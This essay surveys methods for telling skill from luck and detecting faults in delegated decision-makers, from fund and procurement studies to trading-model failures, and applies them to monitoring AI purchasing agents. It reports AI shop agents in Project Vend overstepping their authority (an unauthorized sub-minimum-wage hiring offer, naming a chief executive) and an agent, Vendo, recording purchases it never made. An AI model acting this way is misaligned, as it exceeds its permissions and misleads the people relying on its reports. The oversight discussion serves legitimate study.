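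Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested the two methods on simulated funds whose skill they had set themselves. Kosowski's method found skill too often, even when no fund had any. Fama and French's found it too rarely because the random draw could leave a young fund with very few months of returns. For example, a fund with 23 months of real returns had between 11 and about 42 in its simulated histories. When there are so few months, a few good ones can produce a very high *t*-statistic, which makes luck look more powerful than it is. After Harvey and Liu corrected the problem, the evidence for skill fell between the two earlier results. A firm that compares its AI agents this way should leave out those it launched recently.

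*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* estimated that 75.4% of US share funds from 1975 to 2006 earned just enough to cover their costs, a more favorable finding than Fama and French's. The difference may be partly because a test can easily count a fund with a small shortfall as breaking even.

### Measuring skill in dollars

Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found much stronger evidence of skill, partly because they measured it in dollars. They define a fund's value added in each period as

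*V* = *q* · (*R* − *B*),

where *q* is the fund's size at the start of the period, *R* is its return before fees and *B* is the benchmark's return.

One example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, he beat his benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million, which added about $0.8 million a month. In his last five, he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund grew to more than $10 billion, so he was eventually adding more than $20 million a month. An analyst who looked only at the falling percentage might have attributed his early success to luck.

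Berk and van Binsbergen argue that investors keep adding money to good funds until the returns after fees are no better than the benchmark's. At that point, alpha before fees equals the fee, however skilled the manager is. Fama and French's finding that investors gain little would then be weak evidence about skill, since managers may be collecting the gains from their skill as fees.

By the dollar measure, the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between funds lasted for up to ten years. Current fees predicted a manager's future value added better than past value added did. Investors therefore seem to judge managers on more than their track records.

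The choice of benchmark explains more of the disagreement. Fama and French compared funds with market and style returns that include no costs. Berk and van Binsbergen used index funds from the investment company Vanguard, which investors could have bought. The average fund's returns after fees were about equal to those of the index funds, so the shortfall Fama and French reported largely disappears. However, about half of the $3.2 million came from diversification, and the other half from choosing and timing investments well.

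Fama and French say their results contradict most predictions of the model behind Berk and van Binsbergen's argument. They also found that funds as a whole earned almost exactly the market return before fees, so poor managers offset any skilled ones.

A firm that gives its best purchasing agent bigger jobs should expect a pattern like Lynch's. An agent might save 4% on $1 million of simple orders, then 1% on $20 million of harder ones. The drop in percentage would look like a fault in the agent, even though its total savings had risen from $40,000 to $200,000.

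Counting in dollars doesn't remove luck. The average fund in Fama and French's sample held $648 million. If its return varies around the benchmark by 5% a year, its value added varies by about $32 million, ten times the $3.2 million average. A fund with average value added would need a record of about 400 years to reach a *t*-statistic of 2. Berk and van Binsbergen could detect skill because they combined the records of many funds.

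### Overpayment with and without bribes

Purchasing records have an advantage over investment records, because researchers can compare what different buyers paid for nearly identical goods and sometimes find out why a buyer overpaid. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, Prat, Bandiera and Valletti (2008) distinguish waste that benefits the official who makes the decision (active waste, caused by bribes, for example) from waste that doesn't (passive waste, caused by red tape, for example).

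*Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of 6,068 purchases by 208 Italian public bodies, covering 21 kinds of goods such as paper, desks and laptops. Some bodies consistently paid more than others for equivalent goods. The central administration paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies, with local government in between. If every body had paid what those at the 10th percentile of prices paid, their combined spending would have been 21% lower, according to FREE Policy Briefs.

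To separate the two kinds of waste, Prat and colleagues used the arrival of Consip, a national agency that negotiated fixed prices at which public bodies could buy. Suppose two hospitals each pay €120 for a chair that Consip offers at €100. An official who overpaid because of red tape has good reason to switch, but one who takes a €10 bribe on each chair would lose it by switching, and so will tend to stay with the old supplier. Prat and colleagues found that the bodies that had been overpaying most were the most eager to use Consip, so most of the overpayment was probably passive. They put the passive share at 83% of the total.

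A firm could run the same test on its purchasing agent by adding to some orders a pre-negotiated offer that is clearly cheaper than what the agent usually pays. Suppose an agent that overpays only because it searches badly takes such offers 90% of the time, while one that favors Supplier A takes them 60% of the time. Thirteen offers would be enough to tell the two apart with over 80% power. The offer must suit the order, because otherwise the agent may have good reason to refuse it.

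The Italian buyers weren't entirely free to choose, which weakens the 83% estimate. Central bodies had to use Consip from 2000 to 2002, unless they declared that its products didn't meet their needs. They also paid the highest prices when they bought on their own. Some buyers who paid high prices may therefore have switched to Consip because of the rule and not because they preferred it, in which case the estimated passive share would be too high.

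Lotti and colleagues, who include Valletti, also found that Consip had changed the prices of purchases made without it. Those prices fell by 22% after it entered a market, apparently because officials could see what Consip paid and bargain accordingly. The fall came mainly from complex goods and less competent buyers. But the original research had used these outside purchases as the benchmark for measuring how much buyers saved through Consip:

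| Estimate of the saving from buying through Consip | Saving |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 28% |
| After allowing for the fall in outside prices | 37% |
| After also comparing goods of the same brand | 20% |

Estimates of savings from the same records range from 20% to 37%, depending on such adjustments. The whole range shows that Consip saved money, but it is far too wide to detect a 1% premium.

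The number of orders needed to detect bias also depends on the kind of goods. In the part of the data that Lotti and colleagues analyzed, the standard deviation of prices for one kind of good in one year averaged 78% of the mean price, partly because the goods differed in quality. For lunch vouchers it was 5%. By the sample-size formula for known benchmarks, detecting a 1% bias would take about 47,700 orders at the average standard deviation but 196 for lunch vouchers. A firm should therefore look for bias first in its most standardized purchases.

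### How much depends on the buyer

Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, measured how much prices depend on who is buying. They sorted 16 million public purchases in Russia into narrow groups of similar goods by analyzing the text of the contracts. Each procurement officer buys for an organization such as a school or hospital, so a high price could be due to either the officer or the organization.

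Best and colleagues separated the officer's effect on prices from the organization's by using officers who had worked with several organizations. Suppose a hospital pays 8% above average with officer 1 and 2% above average with officer 2, while a school pays 5% above average with officer 1. Officer 1 then seems to cost 6 points more than officer 2, and the hospital 3 points more than the school. Luck affects these averages and exaggerates the differences between buyers, so Best and colleagues corrected for it.

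Best, Hjort and Szakonyi attribute 39% of the variation in prices to buyers, split about equally between officers and organizations. If the worst quarter of buyers became as good as those at the 75th percentile, total spending would fall by about 12%. Buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer problems such as delays and cost overruns, so they weren't just accepting worse service. But the 39% estimate seems sensitive to the method, because their 2017 draft, *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness, and Consequences for Policy*, put the buyers' share at 60%.

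The records also suggest that good buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted and admitted more bidders. Admitting more bidders matters because a sole approved supplier gets the contract at the maximum price, which happened in 22% of cases. Measures of corruption did not help predict which buyers paid more. This fits the Italian result, though corruption may also be hard to measure. For a firm, overpayment alone is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

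A firm could use the same method if it moved several agents among its plants. If it runs one agent everywhere, or replaces that agent everywhere on the same day, it never has plants running different agents at the same time to compare.

### Screens for rigged bids

An agent may also overpay because its suppliers have agreed who will win, and the others bid high on purpose to make the auction look competitive. Statistical screens test the bids for signs of this. One screen is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average, which is often low when suppliers coordinate. Another divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids. This ratio is high when the losing bids are close together and well above the winning bid.

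| | Competing suppliers | Colluding suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | $9,400, $9,700, $10,000, $10,400, $10,900 | $10,600, $10,950, $11,000, $11,050, $11,100 |
| Coefficient of variation | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Gap ratio | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Real auctions rarely differ so clearly. Suppose bids follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6% in honest auctions and 3% in rigged ones. With five bids per auction, a screen that flags standard deviations below about 2.5% will flag 5% of honest auctions but only 42% of rigged ones. If 50 of 1,000 auctions are rigged, it will flag about 21 rigged auctions and 48 honest ones, so about 70% of its alarms will be false.

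Combining ten auctions among the same suppliers would let the screen catch almost every cartel at the same 5% false-alarm rate. But this assumes that the firm knows how widely honest bids vary. If everyone knows the market price of a standard product, honest bids may also vary by only 3%. The single-auction screen would then flag 42% of honest auctions, and the ten-auction screen would flag almost every group of honest suppliers. The three suppliers that send the manufacturer near-identical quotes for routine orders could easily fail such a test.

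A cartel that knows about the screen can also spread out its losing bids. Investigators can't easily measure how often this works, because they only know for certain about exposed cartels. A screen can't show whether the agent was involved, so its main use is to help the firm choose which auctions to investigate.

### Project Vend's profits and messages

The best-documented AI-run business is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and its partner Andon Labs had Claudius, a version of the model Claude, run the shop. In the first phase, Claudius gave discounts too freely, lost money and let staff persuade it to sell tungsten cubes well below cost.

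The second phase used newer models and went much better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart with heavy weekly losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October. Luck is unlikely to explain the run of profits, because a shop that only breaks even on average has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten profitable weeks in a row if its weeks are independent.

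The profits don't show what caused the improvement, because so much changed. Claudius got better web search, software for tracking customers, and a display of what each item had cost. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. The business added other AI agents and new locations. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if its judgment had stayed the same.

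One of the new agents was an AI manager called Seymour Cash, whose job included stopping the giveaways. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anyone who tracked only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic suspects the business may have become profitable in spite of Seymour.

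Total profit also didn't show losses on individual products. According to The Decoder, custom stress balls had a margin of more than 40%, while hats with the shop's brand lost 50% each. Anthropic isn't entirely sure why Claudius sold the hats so cheaply.

Other faults appeared only in the agents' messages. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract that fixed the price of 400 pounds of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. A staff member warned them in time, so the contract never reached the accounts. Even if it had, a 20% change in onion prices would have cost the shop only $52, which is easy to miss.

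In another case, Claudius responded to reports of shoplifting by offering an employee $10 an hour to work as a security guard. The offer was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. After an employee misled it about a vote on a name for the AI manager, Claudius also announced that another staff member had become the company's chief executive. People had to intervene to put Seymour, the AI manager, in charge.

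Seymour's messages also contained smaller errors. One gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. This error may have been harmless, but a program could catch it immediately. A similar error in a price might take thousands of sales to show up in profits.

Project Vend provides less evidence about how an agent would behave without supervision. Claudius had no payment interface, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Many of its customers were also trying to trick it, which made faults appear sooner than they might in an ordinary shop.

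### Andon Labs' later shops

Andon Labs later opened larger businesses run by AI agents, including Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and a café in Sweden. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the agents hire staff and manage supplies, while people do the physical work. The agent at Andon Market hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs, and the Swedish café passed a labor inspection. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said he didn't think humans could do much better with the original vending machine.

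The article gives no profit figures to support this and no comparison with a shop run by people. Petersson's company also has an interest in the answer. He said the vending business remains one of the best performers, and that the shop and café are messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators. An inspection confirming that the café met labor standards wouldn't show whether the agent pays too much for coffee.

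A smaller test produced a more informative record. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for the attendees, while about 25 *Fortune* journalists sent it requests and tried to trick it. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel paper. But the number of requests overwhelmed it, and it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

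A firm that checked only the deliveries would have seen a success, and one that relied on Vendo's notes would have seen nothing wrong until the last night. Comparing the notes with the suppliers' order confirmations would have revealed the problem days earlier, when someone could still have fixed it cheaply.

### Replacing an agent after a bad quarter

Firms usually change an agent because its results have been bad, and this makes the change look more successful than it was. The manufacturer's agent handles about 225 orders a quarter, so luck alone moves its quarterly average by about 1%. Suppose the firm replaces the agent whenever it pays on average more than 1% above the benchmark in a quarter. A sound agent will have such a quarter 16% of the time, and its average overpayment in those quarters will be about 1.5%. An equally sound replacement will average no overpayment, so the firm will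 credit it with a 1.5% saving that is due entirely to luck.

Best and colleagues have to assume that nothing like this drove the changes of procurement officer in their Russian study. They support the assumption by showing that prices changed sharply when an organization switched officers, and in the direction that the officers' records elsewhere predicted. Project Vend's improvement lasted for months, so a lucky recovery can't explain all of it. But the record doesn't show how much came from the new model, the checks on prices or the customers' loss of interest.

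Random assignment would have settled some of this. Anthropic could have drawn lots each week to decide whether Seymour had to approve Claudius's decisions, then compared profits, refunds and credits between the weeks with and without that requirement. A firm with several plants could draw lots to decide which plants get a new agent first. A plant that had just had a bad quarter would then be as likely to keep the old agent as to get the new one.

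## Investigations of faulty and altered trading models

Records of buyers and fund managers can show that one did worse than another, but rarely why. Investigations of trading firms can sometimes show the cause, because someone later found the fault, worked out when it began and estimated what it cost. At AXA Rosenberg, a programming error disabled part of an investment model in 2007. At Two Sigma, according to US authorities, an employee secretly changed the settings of live models between 2021 and 2023. Neither firm used an AI agent like today's, but both relied on software to choose investments.

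### AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion

AXA Rosenberg managed 1,421 portfolios for institutional clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms, describes what went wrong there in its settlement order, *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The firm's model made decisions largely without human involvement and had three parts. The Alpha Model rated companies by their earnings and valuation. The Risk Model estimated the risks specific to each company and the "common factor" risks that affect many shares at once, such as a slump in the car industry. The Optimizer weighed these figures against each other and recommended a portfolio for each client.

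In April 2007 the firm introduced a new Risk Model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the Optimizer. Some parts of the Risk Model reported risk as a percentage and others as a decimal, so the Optimizer had to convert the decimals, but the new code failed to do this. If the Risk Model sent a 6% risk from industries as 0.06, the Optimizer would treat it as 0.06%, a hundred times too small.

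Suppose the Optimizer combined the two kinds of risk in the usual way, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The error could then reverse its ranking of two portfolios:

| Portfolio | Company risk | Industry risk | True total | Total with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across industries | 3.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Heavy in banks | 2.9% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 2.9% |

The error let clients' portfolios build up large bets on particular industries, rather than steering money into bad companies. Those bets could win or lose, so the error probably affected the swings in clients' returns more than their average return. The 2008 financial crisis was also a plausible explanation for almost any poor result.

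A firm can detect larger swings in returns much sooner than a small average loss. In steady markets, about ten daily returns would be enough to detect an increase in yearly risk from 3.6% to 6.7% with 80% power. But markets were far from steady in 2008, when most portfolios swung more than before.

The portfolios' holdings were better evidence, because anyone can add up how much of a portfolio is in each industry without waiting for returns. Some clients complained that their portfolios had too much money in certain industries and had underperformed. The SEC attributes both problems partly to the error.

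### Discovery and concealment

The firm ran simulations with the new Risk Model before introducing it, but the error didn't show up in them, and nobody independent checked the programmers' code. The order doesn't explain why the simulations didn't reveal the error. The faulty model could easily have passed a test based mainly on average returns.

A more direct test is to change one input sharply and see whether the output changes. If doubling every industry's risk leaves the recommended portfolio almost unchanged, the Optimizer is barely using the risk figures. The manufacturer could test its purchasing agent the same way, by raising Supplier A's delivery charge on a saved order from $50 to $5,000. If the agent still picks Supplier A, it is probably ignoring the charge.

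In June 2009, an employee comparing another new Risk Model with the 2007 version noticed unexpected results that led him to the missing conversion. Comparing two models on the same data largely removes the effect of market luck, as does running two agents in parallel. But he found the error 26 months after it was made, and only because the firm happened to be building a new version.

The employee wanted to correct the error immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and the model's creator, told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and not to fix it yet, according to an SEC (2011) press release. The firm's rules required staff to report any control failure that cost $25,000 or more to senior management, but the model's developers made only rudimentary estimates of what this failure cost.

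In July 2009, the firm blamed market volatility when a client asked about poor results. In August, it told another client that the disabled part of the Risk Model was working. The first explanation was hard to disprove because volatility had been high and could have caused poor returns even if the model had worked perfectly.

A team in London had been testing the model since early 2009 because clients had complained. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in early September colleagues admitted it existed. The firm corrected the model for US portfolios that month and for the rest by early November. In October, Rosenberg told the board he knew of no significant mistakes in the model.

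The chief executive learned of the error in late November. The firm told the SEC in March 2010, after hearing that inspectors were coming, and told its clients in April, three years after the error began. It agreed to pay $217 million to clients and a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. Neither the firm nor Rosenberg admitted or denied the findings.

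### Reconstructing what the error cost

The firm hired Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy, to work out how much each client had lost. For each month, Cornerstone estimated how much extra exposure to the common factors the error might have given a portfolio. In simplified form, the effect on the client that month was

*W* · (*e*₁*r*₁ + *e*₂*r*₂ + …),

where *W* is the money in the portfolio, each *e* is the extra exposure to one factor and each *r* is that factor's return.

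For example, suppose the error moved 4% of a $50 million portfolio into banks, and banks returned 10 percentage points less that month than the shares the client would otherwise have held. The error cost the client $200,000. Cornerstone assumed the client would have kept this money invested, so it carried each month's correction forward to the end of the period.

The losses came to $216.8 million across 608 portfolios, or about $357,000 each. If the average affected portfolio held $50 million, it lost about 0.3% a year. If its returns varied around the benchmark by 5% a year, the *t*-statistic for that loss would take more than 1,200 years to reach 2. Cornerstone knew what the error did, so it could estimate the loss from two and a half years of data by applying the same market returns to the portfolio with and without the extra exposure, which removed most of the luck.

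The $217 million still depends on how the industries happened to perform. If the industries that clients held too much of had done well, the same error would have made money, and this may have happened in some of the other 813 portfolios. The total is a reasonable basis for compensation, but it doesn't measure how serious the mistake was. (The press release on Rosenberg links the whole loss to late disclosure. The order's account, which attributes it to the error, fits Cornerstone's method better, since the method counted every month in which the error affected an account.)

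Pittman (2017), in *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, disputes that a perfect portfolio exists for comparison. Managers constantly revise their models, and Pittman regards the decision to correct a flaw as an investment decision like any other. Pittman's former law firm represented AXA Rosenberg, but the point is fair. It makes the exact size of a loss debatable, because different assumptions about what a correct model would have held give different totals. It is a weaker defense of the error itself, since nobody intended the Optimizer to mix decimals with percentages.

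### Two Sigma's altered settings

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses models to forecast the prices of securities. In September 2025, the SEC charged a former employee, Jian Wu, with secretly changing at least 14 models that he had created or helped create, between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu told the firm these models produced unique forecasts, but that his changes caused them to largely replicate forecasts from the firm's other models.

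A model that copies another model's forecast can look as good as the original when judged by its profits, because it earns as much on average. Suppose a firm trades on two forecasts, and the returns from each vary by 3% a year. If the forecasts are independent, the combined returns vary by √(3² + 3²), or 4.2%. If the second is a copy of the first, they vary by 6%. The average profit is the same in both cases, but a firm that thought the copy was independent takes about 40% more risk than it intended.

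Comparing the models' forecasts would reveal the copying much sooner. If two unrelated models each rated 1,000 shares at random, the correlation between their ratings would usually be within 0.06 of zero, so a correlation near 1 would stand out on the first day. But a firm that checks for this only when it approves a model will miss changes made afterwards.

The SEC's separate 2025 order against Two Sigma found that the changes had earned some funds more than $400 million and cost others about $165 million. The funds together gained more than $235 million, so a manager who watched only the firm's total profit would have seen an improvement. Two Sigma repaid the funds and accounts that lost money.

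The changes came to light in August 2023, when the firm began monitoring the database that held the models' settings. Many employees had unrestricted access to the database. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports the SEC's finding that staff had raised this problem years before. The firm took four years to address it and paid $90 million in penalties.

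Federal prosecutors in Manhattan brought a criminal case against Wu on the same day as the SEC's charges, and described it in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*. The indictment alleges that he tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and changed their settings after the firm approved them. It also alleges that after the firm discovered his scheme, he made more unauthorized changes to hide the earlier ones. His pay rose from $2.8 million in 2021 to about $23 million in 2022.

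These are allegations, and Wu denies responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 court filing, he blamed weak controls and reckless investment decisions at Two Sigma, and said researchers commonly changed their models without approval. He was trying to find out who at the firm had spoken to investors and journalists, so that he could sue for defamation. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that this lawsuit ended in 2024. As of September 2025, Wu was a fugitive, and prosecutors were seeking to seize his Manhattan apartment.

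Wu's claim about common practice matters for judging the evidence, even if it is no defense. Finding an unapproved change can at most double the odds that a researcher is corrupt if half of all honest researchers make such changes, but it can raise those odds as much as a hundredfold if only one honest researcher in a hundred does. A firm that enforces its approval rules therefore gets much better evidence from its change records.

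### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Some faults show up in the results almost immediately. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions, and it lost more than $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The feature split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted those shares without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

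In July 2012, Knight replaced Power Peg with new code that reused the same on-off setting. A technician forgot to install the new code on one of eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. When the setting came on, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and kept sending more orders.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. AXA Rosenberg's error cost clients about $890 per minute of market trading, but it lasted so long that the total was almost half of Knight's loss.

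Even at Knight, staff could see from the results that something was wrong before they knew the cause. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.

Knight had more specific evidence of the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., its own system sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Simply comparing the number of shares customers had ordered with the number Knight was trying to trade would also have revealed the fault within moments. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to an SEC (2013) press release.

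### How the London Whale's losses stayed hidden

JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The press called the trades the "London Whale" because of their size. The losses were far larger than Knight's but took months to become public, because the valuations and risk figures were unreliable.

As losses mounted, the traders moved away from valuing their positions at the midpoint between the prices that buyers and sellers were quoting, according to a summary of the Senate's findings in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. Small changes like this matter when positions are large. If a contract trades between $99 and $101, someone with $10 billion of it can report an extra $50 million by valuing it at $100.50 instead of $100. The reported results then reflect the trader's valuation method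 as much as the trader's decisions.

The bank also changed how it calculated value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. It made the change during the period of the losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*. The bank's own report later described a spreadsheet formula error that made VaR too low, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). If such an error halves VaR, a trader can double a position without appearing to take more risk.

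GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* says the model's errors masked the losses. However, VaR measures possible losses, so the faulty model could hide the growing danger but not money the bank had already lost. The valuations could hide losses that had already happened.

Either problem also makes the other harder to find. Suppose a firm expects losses above its VaR on one day in 20. If a formula error halves the VaR figure and returns follow a bell curve, such losses will happen on about one day in five. By counting them, the firm would have an 80% chance of detecting the error after about 32 trading days. But if traders hide losses on bad days by changing their valuations, the count will be too low, and the faulty risk model may pass the test.

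Press reports in early April 2012 questioned the size of the bets. On April 13, the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called the matter a "tempest in a teapot", although the trades had already lost more than $1 billion. The bank disclosed a serious problem in May. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), a Senate investigation concluded that the bank had tried to hide the losses from regulators and the public, and that its regulator had failed to discover the trades and investigate them properly.

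### What exposed each fault

| | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma | Knight Capital | London Whale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Missing conversion of risk figures | Alleged secret changes to settings | Old code left on one server | Huge risky trades, favorable valuations and a faulty risk model |
| Time to discovery | 26 months | Up to 21 months | Minutes to notice; about 45 minutes to stop | Several months |
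| What the results showed | Poor returns that volatility could explain | Gains for some funds, losses for others | Enormous unwanted positions | Losses and risks that looked too small |
| What exposed the fault | Comparison of two versions of the model | Monitoring of the settings database | Staff watching positions | Press reports about the size of the trades |
| How investigators reconstructed the harm | Extra exposure multiplied by market returns, month by month | Gains and losses for affected funds | Losses on the unwanted positions | Internal records, emails and call transcripts |

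No statistical test of average returns appears to have exposed any of these faults. Complaints from AXA Rosenberg's clients about poor returns led the London team to investigate, but the team couldn't tell from the returns alone whether the fault lay in the model, the market or the managers' strategy. At Two Sigma, the favorable total could have discouraged anyone from looking for a fault.

The investigations also needed different kinds of evidence. Knight's unwanted trades were distinct from its normal business, so measuring the loss was fairly easy. In the London Whale case, the harder task was finding out who had known what. Compliance Week reports that Senate investigators spent nine months on it and reviewed nearly 90,000 documents. At AXA Rosenberg, the SEC got help from a senior executive who had wanted to tell the chief executive about the error. The senior executive drew on knowledge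 of the models to give investigators detailed and credible information, according to an SEC (2012) statement.

A firm investigating an AI agent may have no such insider, and the agent's own explanation may be of little use. The firm would therefore rely more on records of the agent's inputs, settings and choices.

### Version records and change approval

A firm can use a version record to detect changes to an agent without a long wait for results. Before each purchase, software that the agent doesn't control can compute a hash, a short code derived from the agent's instructions, settings, tools and model version. Even a small change to these almost always produces a different hash. If the hash doesn't match the approved one, the firm learns of the change on the first order, whereas a test on prices would take 1,770 orders.

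A similar check across Knight's eight servers could have revealed the missing installation before August 1. At Two Sigma, it could have detected changes to the settings of approved models. The person who made those changes allegedly tried to conceal them, so the check would have been reliable only if that person couldn't also edit the record.

Version records can also help a firm measure the cost of a change. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that someone altered its purchasing agent's settings 300 orders ago. It reruns those orders with the approved settings and the original quotes, and finds that the altered agent's choices cost 1% more on average. If the cost difference between the two versions has a standard deviation of 3% per order, the estimated loss is $30,000, with a 95% margin of about $10,000 either way. If the manufacturer had only prices and benchmarks to compare, with the usual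 15% scatter, the margin would be about $51,000.

Such a rerun needs the old code and settings as well as the saved orders. The SEC required AXA Rosenberg to have an independent consultant review how it documented errors and kept old versions of its code. A rerun, like parallel running, compares quotes, not final costs.

Formal approval is useful only if the people giving it know what they are approving. AXA Rosenberg told clients that its investment committee reviewed changes to the model, but the committee rarely met. When it approved the correction in September 2009, some members didn't know they were correcting an error. Prosecutors allege that Wu tested his models at Two Sigma on misleading data, so the firm would have approved them based on false results. The person who proposes a change therefore shouldn't also choose the only data used to test it.

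JPMorgan's risk model had similar weaknesses. According to Insider Monkey, its author had never built a value-at-risk model before and worked for the traders, not the risk managers. Someone also had to enter key trading data into the model by hand every day. A record of the approved version wouldn't have prevented mistakes in those entries.

A version record also can't detect a fault that was there when the firm approved the model. AXA Rosenberg's error was part of the official version for more than two years, so every hash would have matched. Nor can a version record detect that a purchasing agent favors Supplier A because of something the supplier writes in its quotes, since only the agent's inputs change and its settings stay the same.

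### Faults that nobody found

These cases can't show how common faulty models are, because researchers can study only the faults that someone discovered. The SEC described its actions against AXA Rosenberg and its co-founder as the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model, but that doesn't mean earlier models had few errors. Pittman describes building models as an error-prone process in which managers routinely find and correct mistakes. He also argues that firms shouldn't have to disclose most of these mistakes, and where firms follow that view, few ordinary errors will appear in the public record.

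Known cases also overrepresent obvious faults. Suppose 50 firms have an obvious fault like Knight's and always discover it, while another 50 have a small, steady bias and discover it 10% of the time. Investigators will know of 55 faults, and 50 of those (91%) will be obvious, although obvious faults make up only half the total.

The time to discovery is misleading for a similar reason. Suppose hidden faults last five years on average, with the same chance of discovery each month. Three years after they began, only 45% will have been discovered, and those will have lasted 1.4 years on average. AXA Rosenberg's 26 months and Two Sigma's 21 are therefore examples of how long a hidden fault can last, and the typical figure could be much higher.

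Faults that happen to make money are probably the most likely to escape notice. If AXA Rosenberg's extra industry bets had made money, clients would have had less reason to complain, and the London team might never have started testing the model. The same error might then have disappeared unnoticed when the firm introduced its next Risk Model. A firm that plants faults in its own model avoids part of this problem, because it knows how many there are to find.

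## How people and AI models judge decisions

Reviewers can miss faults that make money, partly because of outcome bias, the habit of rating the same decision higher or lower depending on how it turned out. A firm that asks its staff or an AI model to review an agent's purchases also needs to know how reliable those reviewers are.

### Outcome bias in people

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments with undergraduates. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students knew these odds, so the result gave them no further information about the decision. They still rated the decision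 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

The researchers asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. The ratings of all four students who believed they had ignored the outcome showed it too.

People also judge a decision by how the rejected option turned out. In another experiment, 40 students rated people who chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. Those who took the gamble scored 7.5 if they won and −6.5 if they lost. Those who took the $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A purchasing agent that turned down Supplier B could look wise just because B later had a fire.

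The last experiment is the closest to delegation. Students imagined that a classmate would twice choose a deck to draw a card from for both of them, and that each red card would win them $20 apiece. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the unknown deck has few red cards, but not after a red card.

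Of the 29 students who read that both choices won, 13 became more willing to let the classmate keep deciding and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that both lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing, although the losing classmate had made the better decision.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two versions' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

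| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | *d* in 2023 | *d* in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The students in the 1988 study rated both versions, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. The 2023 design is closer to a firm's situation, because a reviewer sees only what happened. Neither study included people who saw no outcome, so the studies can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

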